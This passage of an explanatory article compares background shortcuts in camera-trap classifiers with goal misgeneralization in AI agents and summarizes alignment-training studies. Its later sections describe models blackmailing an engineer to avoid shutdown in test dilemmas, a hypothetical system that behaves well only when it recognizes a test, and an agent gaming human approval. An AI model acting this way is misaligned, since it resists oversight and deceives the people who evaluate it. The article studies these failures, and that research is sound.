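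Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. In Doñana, both AI systems overestimated wild boar occupancy where boar were scarce and underestimated it where they were common. The typical estimate across the park was 83 percent, close to the experts' 90 percent, but the best-fitting occupancy model for DeepFaune's labels had no geographic variation. The park-wide estimate might be good enough for a manager who wants a single figure, but deciding which part of the park to protect requires knowing how occupancy varies within it.

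### Checking a classifier at new sites

The first step is to label a sample from every new site, including pictures that the classifier assigned to the species of interest. For occupancy, a person can start with the picture with the highest classifier confidence at each camera and continue until one shows the species. In the example with ten false labels at stream cameras, this would take 26 checks if one picture per camera were enough, and it would remove the false preference. Finding missed animals also requires a random sample of the remaining pictures.

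The next step is to compare the errors by habitat. If 47 of 50 "cat" labels are correct in forest and 30 of 50 beside streams, the difference is too large to be due to chance, provided that the pictures come from many cameras. Finally, the project can estimate occupancy or activity at the labelled sites separately from each set of labels and compare the results. With only a few sites, both estimates will be too uncertain for agreement between them to mean much.

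Experts also mislabel pictures. In Doñana, experts re-examined 1,357 pictures they had labelled empty but where MegaDetector had found something, and changed 370 of the labels. In Gabon, brightening a dark picture that experts had called blank revealed a small antelope that the classifier had correctly identified. It is therefore worth rechecking disagreements before counting them as classifier errors. Whytock and colleagues recommend repeating the checks regularly, since changes in season or field methods can alter accuracy.

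A project with more time for labelling could use the classifier only to remove empty pictures and have a person identify the rest. Lonsinger and colleagues found that this gave reliable occupancy estimates and reduced the work by 97.7 percent.

Haucke and colleagues developed a way to choose which pictures to check. Their occupancy model treats a classifier's score as uncertain evidence that a species is present. Suppose a species that uses a site has a 20 percent chance of appearing there on a given day, or odds of one to four. A score that is 12 times as likely with the species as without it raises the odds to three to one, or a 75 percent chance. The method then selects the camera-days whose review should most reduce uncertainty in the final estimates, and an expert checks them. With SpeciesNet's scores on iWildCam pictures, estimates for the median species came close to those from full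 human labelling after at most 50 reviews, each covering about 35 pictures.

The method assumes that pictures without the species have similar scores at every site, but for most species, scores on days labeled as absences were higher at sites where the species lived. Haucke and colleagues suspect both that the labels miss some animals and that the classifier is biased. A classifier that gives high scores to a species' usual scenery would produce the same pattern, so it would be sensible to reserve some of the reviews for randomly chosen days in each habitat.

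## From background cues to misgeneralized goals in AI agents

A camera-trap classifier only labels pictures, but many newer AI systems are agents, which choose a series of actions to complete a task. A proxy that an agent has learned can therefore affect everything it does. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this failure experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They cite the Caltech camera-trap study by Beery and colleagues as an earlier case of models relying on spurious correlations.

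### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent still dodged obstacles well, but it had apparently learned to run right rather than get the coin.

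An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible and found that their agent's reward hardly changed, much as an image classifier that relies on the background might give the same label after the animal is erased.

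The agent could also have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting it pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. The critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward, nevertheless gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions.

### Two definitions

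Langosco and colleagues say that an agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. To distinguish this from incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first formula averages the probability of the path over agents that pursue various rewards R, and the second averages it over policies d that need not pursue anything. The weights η are the prior plausibility of each reward or policy. If the agent earns little reward and p_agent is on average the larger of the two probabilities, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to a goal's old position had a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed, compared with 6.7 percent for one that got stuck when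 its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments grow.

Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't need rewards, so it covers any trained model. In the new conditions, the model must still be capable of the intended task, but its behaviour must fit a different one. They count a model as capable if a little further training or a better prompt would quickly make it do the task well. In one example, they gave a language model ten worked arithmetic problems, each with two unknown quantities that it had to ask about. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" because it had learned to always ask a question first, even though it could do the sum.

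### Whether a camera-trap classifier fits

Shah and colleagues count shortcuts in image classifiers as goal misgeneralization. One of their examples is a classifier that labelled animals as wolves whenever there was snow, because all the wolves in its training pictures were in snow. They describe its misgeneralized goal as detecting snow. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious, because capability and goal are hard to separate when a model learns from labelled examples. An agent that runs past a coin still shows that it can move skilfully, but a classifier that labels a deer "coyote" produces only the wrong label.

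The pattern of errors can help show whether a classifier has learned a proxy. If it has, its errors should match the proxy's predictions and change when those predictions change. Suppose camera A's training pictures mostly showed coyotes and camera D's mostly showed bobcats. A project then tests the classifier on 100 deer pictures from each of two new cameras, one with a background like camera A's and one with a background like camera D's. In every row of this invented example, the classifier labels 60 of the 100 pictures correctly at each camera.

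| Cause of the errors | Wrong labels at the camera like A | Wrong labels at the camera like D |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the background | 32 coyote, 3 bobcat, 5 other | 3 coyote, 32 bobcat, 5 other |
| Confuses deer with coyotes everywhere | 32 coyote, 3 bobcat, 5 other | 32 coyote, 3 bobcat, 5 other |
| Scattered | 10 coyote, 8 bobcat, 22 other | 10 coyote, 8 bobcat, 22 other |

Accuracy isn't enough to tell the three classifiers apart, and errors at a single camera aren't enough to tell the first two apart. A project could choose the matching cameras using a model trained on empty pictures to recognize which training camera took each one. Putting the same deer on different backgrounds would be a stronger test than comparing the two new cameras, which may also differ in light or distance.

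The models fooled by the Texas fountain probably come closest to meeting Shah and colleagues' definition. Their errors were all in the same direction, and they labelled the scene correctly once the fountain was gone, so they could still recognize an empty scene. Most camera-trap classifiers fit it less well. They seem to rely on the animal when it is clear and on the place when it isn't, so no single unintended task describes what they do.

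### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source. These models may behave differently elsewhere, and their scores can't be used to identify the ones that learned the intended rule.

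The researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the initial weights. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the best and worst networks probably differed by about ten points.

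They found something similar with ten models that detect diabetic eye disease. The models' scores varied more on a type of retinal camera that had supplied no training images than on the standard test. Two of the models gave almost equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed on the new type.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a shortcut improves the score on the training data. In those cases, they would expect identically trained models to share the defect. Camera traps often seem to be such a case. In the example of cameras A and B, using the place to label unclear pictures raised the random-split score, so the data favoured the shortcut. In CoinRun, running right and getting the coin earned the same reward in training, so the data didn't favour either.

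Retraining with different seeds can reveal underspecification but can't rule it out. Langosco and colleagues' agents misgeneralized in the same way across several seeds, presumably because running right is easier to learn. Comparing only accuracy can also hide differences. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions, D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks averaged 25.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, yet pairs of them disagreed on about half of the pictures on average. A project whose ten classifiers all have the same accuracy at a new camera should therefore compare their individual labels too. Even if the labels matched, all ten could be relying on the background.

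### The case for carrying the lesson over

In both settings, the training data can fit both the intended rule and a proxy, or even favour the proxy, and more data of the same kind won't fix this. The agent in *CoinRun* trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was at the end of every one. Training on those levels helped it handle new obstacles, much as more pictures from the same cameras help a classifier handle new poses. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states formally that if a training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in new conditions. The result doesn't establish how likely this is.

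The right kind of variation also helps in both settings. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues placed it anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level, and the agent then pursued coins wherever they were. These results are encouraging if you can guess the proxy, but 2 percent won't always be enough. In a maze where the reward was always near one corner, the agent kept using the corner as a proxy until the researchers spread the reward over quite a large area. At camera A, the background was still worth using when the animal was unclear, even though 10 percent of the pictures showed deer. A few counterexamples can be enough when two rules otherwise work equally well in training, but they may not be if the proxy also improves the training score.

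### The case against

A classifier doesn't plan, so if it follows a proxy, it produces a wrong label, whereas an agent can use all its skill to pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that chose the wrong spheres, the agent followed the bot and scored far worse than if it had acted randomly.

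Greater capability can therefore make things worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a model of the world and a biased estimate of reward. A better world model would help it plan more effectively towards the wrong goal. In camera-trap work, larger pre-trained models have mostly raised scores at unseen cameras, but we should not expect the same benefit for an agent with the wrong goal.

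A classifier also can't recognize when it is being tested. Shah and colleagues imagine two very capable systems that behave identically throughout training, one because it has the intended goal and the other because it knows its developers may shut it down if it misbehaves. Holding out more situations for testing wouldn't distinguish the two, because the second system would behave well whenever it recognized a test. Recent language models often suspect that they are being tested, and the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives this as the reason Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared perfectly aligned in Anthropic's evaluations.

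A classifier's answers are also easier to check than an agent's. Experts sometimes mislabel pictures, but they can usually agree on whether one shows a deer. An agent may take hundreds of steps that each look reasonable. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses process reward models, which score intermediate steps as well as the final answer. The evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics, where a person or program can check each step, and it doesn't show that these models can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

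Finally, the cues in a photograph are all in its pixels. People can list some by looking, such as the fountain, the palms and the date strip, though others, such as a slight colour tint, are harder to find. An agent's proxy can be much more abstract. In one of Shah and colleagues' hypothetical examples, a coding system learns to get people to approve its changes instead of learning to write good software. That goal can't be erased like an object in a photograph, and both goals lead to the same actions until the system finds a way to get approval without writing good software.

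Most of these differences make agents harder to test than classifiers. A method that can't find a proxy in a camera-trap model is therefore unlikely to be enough for an agent, but success with camera-trap models is only weak evidence that a method will work for agents. Agents are easier to test in one respect, because researchers can rerun a game or a written scenario with a single detail changed, which is difficult to do at a camera-trap site.

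### Training on the test in language models

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in Anthropic's Claude models. The tests are fictional dilemmas in which the model can achieve its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of cases across three such tests. The researchers then trained it on different collections of text, measured in tokens (short pieces of words).

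| Additional training | Amount | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good choices | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas like the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not in separate automated audits. This resembles a classifier that improves on pictures from familiar cameras but not on those from new ones. The advice data were much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. Yet the model trained on them had the best overall result in an older version of the audit, ahead of models trained on 10 and 28 times as much test-like data.

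Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than only demonstrating good behaviour. Their comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of teaching principles, because the answers in the advice data were also better. Claude had rewritten each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour on the tests was 19 percent. Rewriting the answers to the test-like dilemmas in the same way would show how much of the improvement in the audits came from the kind of situation and how much from the quality of the answers.

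Two other results look more like background cues. On one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour depended partly on the name. Nearly all the safety training for that generation of models also consisted of ordinary chats, without the software tools that the models had in the tests. When the researchers added tools to the training chats and varied the instructions more, scores on the dilemmas improved faster, even though the tools were of no use in the chats. This is rather like pasting an animal onto more backgrounds, but the researchers changed the tools and instructions together, so it is unclear which mattered.

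The evidence on how far such training carries over is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and that such benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports little difference in realistic chat and agent tests between training one of its models on documents about aligned AI and training it on documents about misaligned AI. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) lists anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment as one reason for Anthropic to study its models' internal workings.

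Training a model to do better on known tests can also improve its behaviour outside those tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to improve scores on public safety benchmarks. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark that the agents had not used and in longer behavioural audits. Researchers already knew how to measure these failures, so the result is less informative about proxies that nobody has thought of.

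### Finding proxies in agents

One approach is to search for situations where the proxy and the intended goal conflict. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a situation and the reward the agent gets. An agent that always runs right has high regret when the coin is behind it, so training to reduce the highest regret should concentrate on such levels even if nobody has identified the proxy. Group DRO does something similar with cameras, but it can only give more weight to pictures the project already has. The regret method requires developers to be able to train the agent in the situations it finds and reward the right behaviour there. Both are easy in a video game but much harder if the proxy fails only after deployment.

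Researchers can also make the agent's rule readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policies are decision trees, which choose each action through a series of simple questions. In its case study, the goal was always in the top right corner of a small grid during training, and the researchers then moved it. If the tree doesn't use the goal's position, a reader can tell that the agent isn't following the goal, even before it is moved. Large language models are too complicated to read this way, so the digest *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june* recommends tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but only as a source of hypotheses that researchers then check independently. Heat maps are similarly useful as a source of hypotheses about camera-trap models.

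Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict an agent's goals from its training. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, most of them first for one object and then for another. They then offered each agent every possible pair from 24 objects, including some with new shapes and colours, and recorded which it reached first. To check whether these choices were consistent, they scored each object using some of the pairs and used the scores to predict the choices in the others. The scores predicted 89.73 percent of these choices correctly, compared with about half for guessing. The agents' choices were therefore largely consistent, although they had not been trained to choose between two objects.

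Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. Someone who knew only the latest training goal would therefore miss part of what the agent had learned. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 percent of 102 trials. The feature that an agent learns to prefer evidently depends on the objects, the network or the training, so a list of likely proxies from one experiment may not apply to another.
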